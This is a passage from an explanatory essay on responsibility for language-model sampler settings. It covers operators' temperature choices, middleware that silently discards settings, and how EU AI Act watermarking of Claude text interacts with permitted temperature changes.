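Operators are still responsible for where they use the output. Anyone who builds on a model at temperature 1 should know that it will occasionally pick an unlikely token. If a clinic sends out unchecked dosage advice and one message is wrong, it can't put all the blame on a temperature it wasn't allowed to change. The health-care worker in the GPT-5 thread lost one way of reducing that risk, and has to find another or stop using the model for such decisions.

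Operators who control the sampler bear more of the responsibility. One who runs DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 1.5 and publishes incoherent text has ignored DeepSeek's specific warning about it. But departing from the advice isn't careless in itself. Someone who has compared 0.3 with 0.6 on their own documents and found fewer errors at 0.3 has a better reason for their choice than someone who never tested the default. Operators who change the settings can't rely on the developer's scores, though, because those describe the model at other settings.

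Software between the operator and the developer can also discard the temperature setting. Agno's users who set the temperature to 0 got the default without being told, so Agno was at fault. OpenRouter discards the temperature for some Claude models too, but it documents this, so an operator who relies on the setting anyway has less of an excuse.

Watermarking is the clearest case where the law affects a sampler setting. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires machine-readable marking of AI-generated content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks text from models launched in the EU after that date, wherever it offers them. In November, Anthropic also began marking text from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models whose mark may be missing when a request changes the sampler settings.

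An operator of Sonnet 4.6 can therefore choose a permitted temperature for good reasons and produce text that isn't reliably marked. The Act places the duty to mark text on providers, which could mean Anthropic, a firm that sells its own product built on Claude, or both. The Act has no rule on sampler settings, so it's unclear how the two would divide the blame. The question is unlikely to come up with models whose settings are locked, because operators can't change the temperature.
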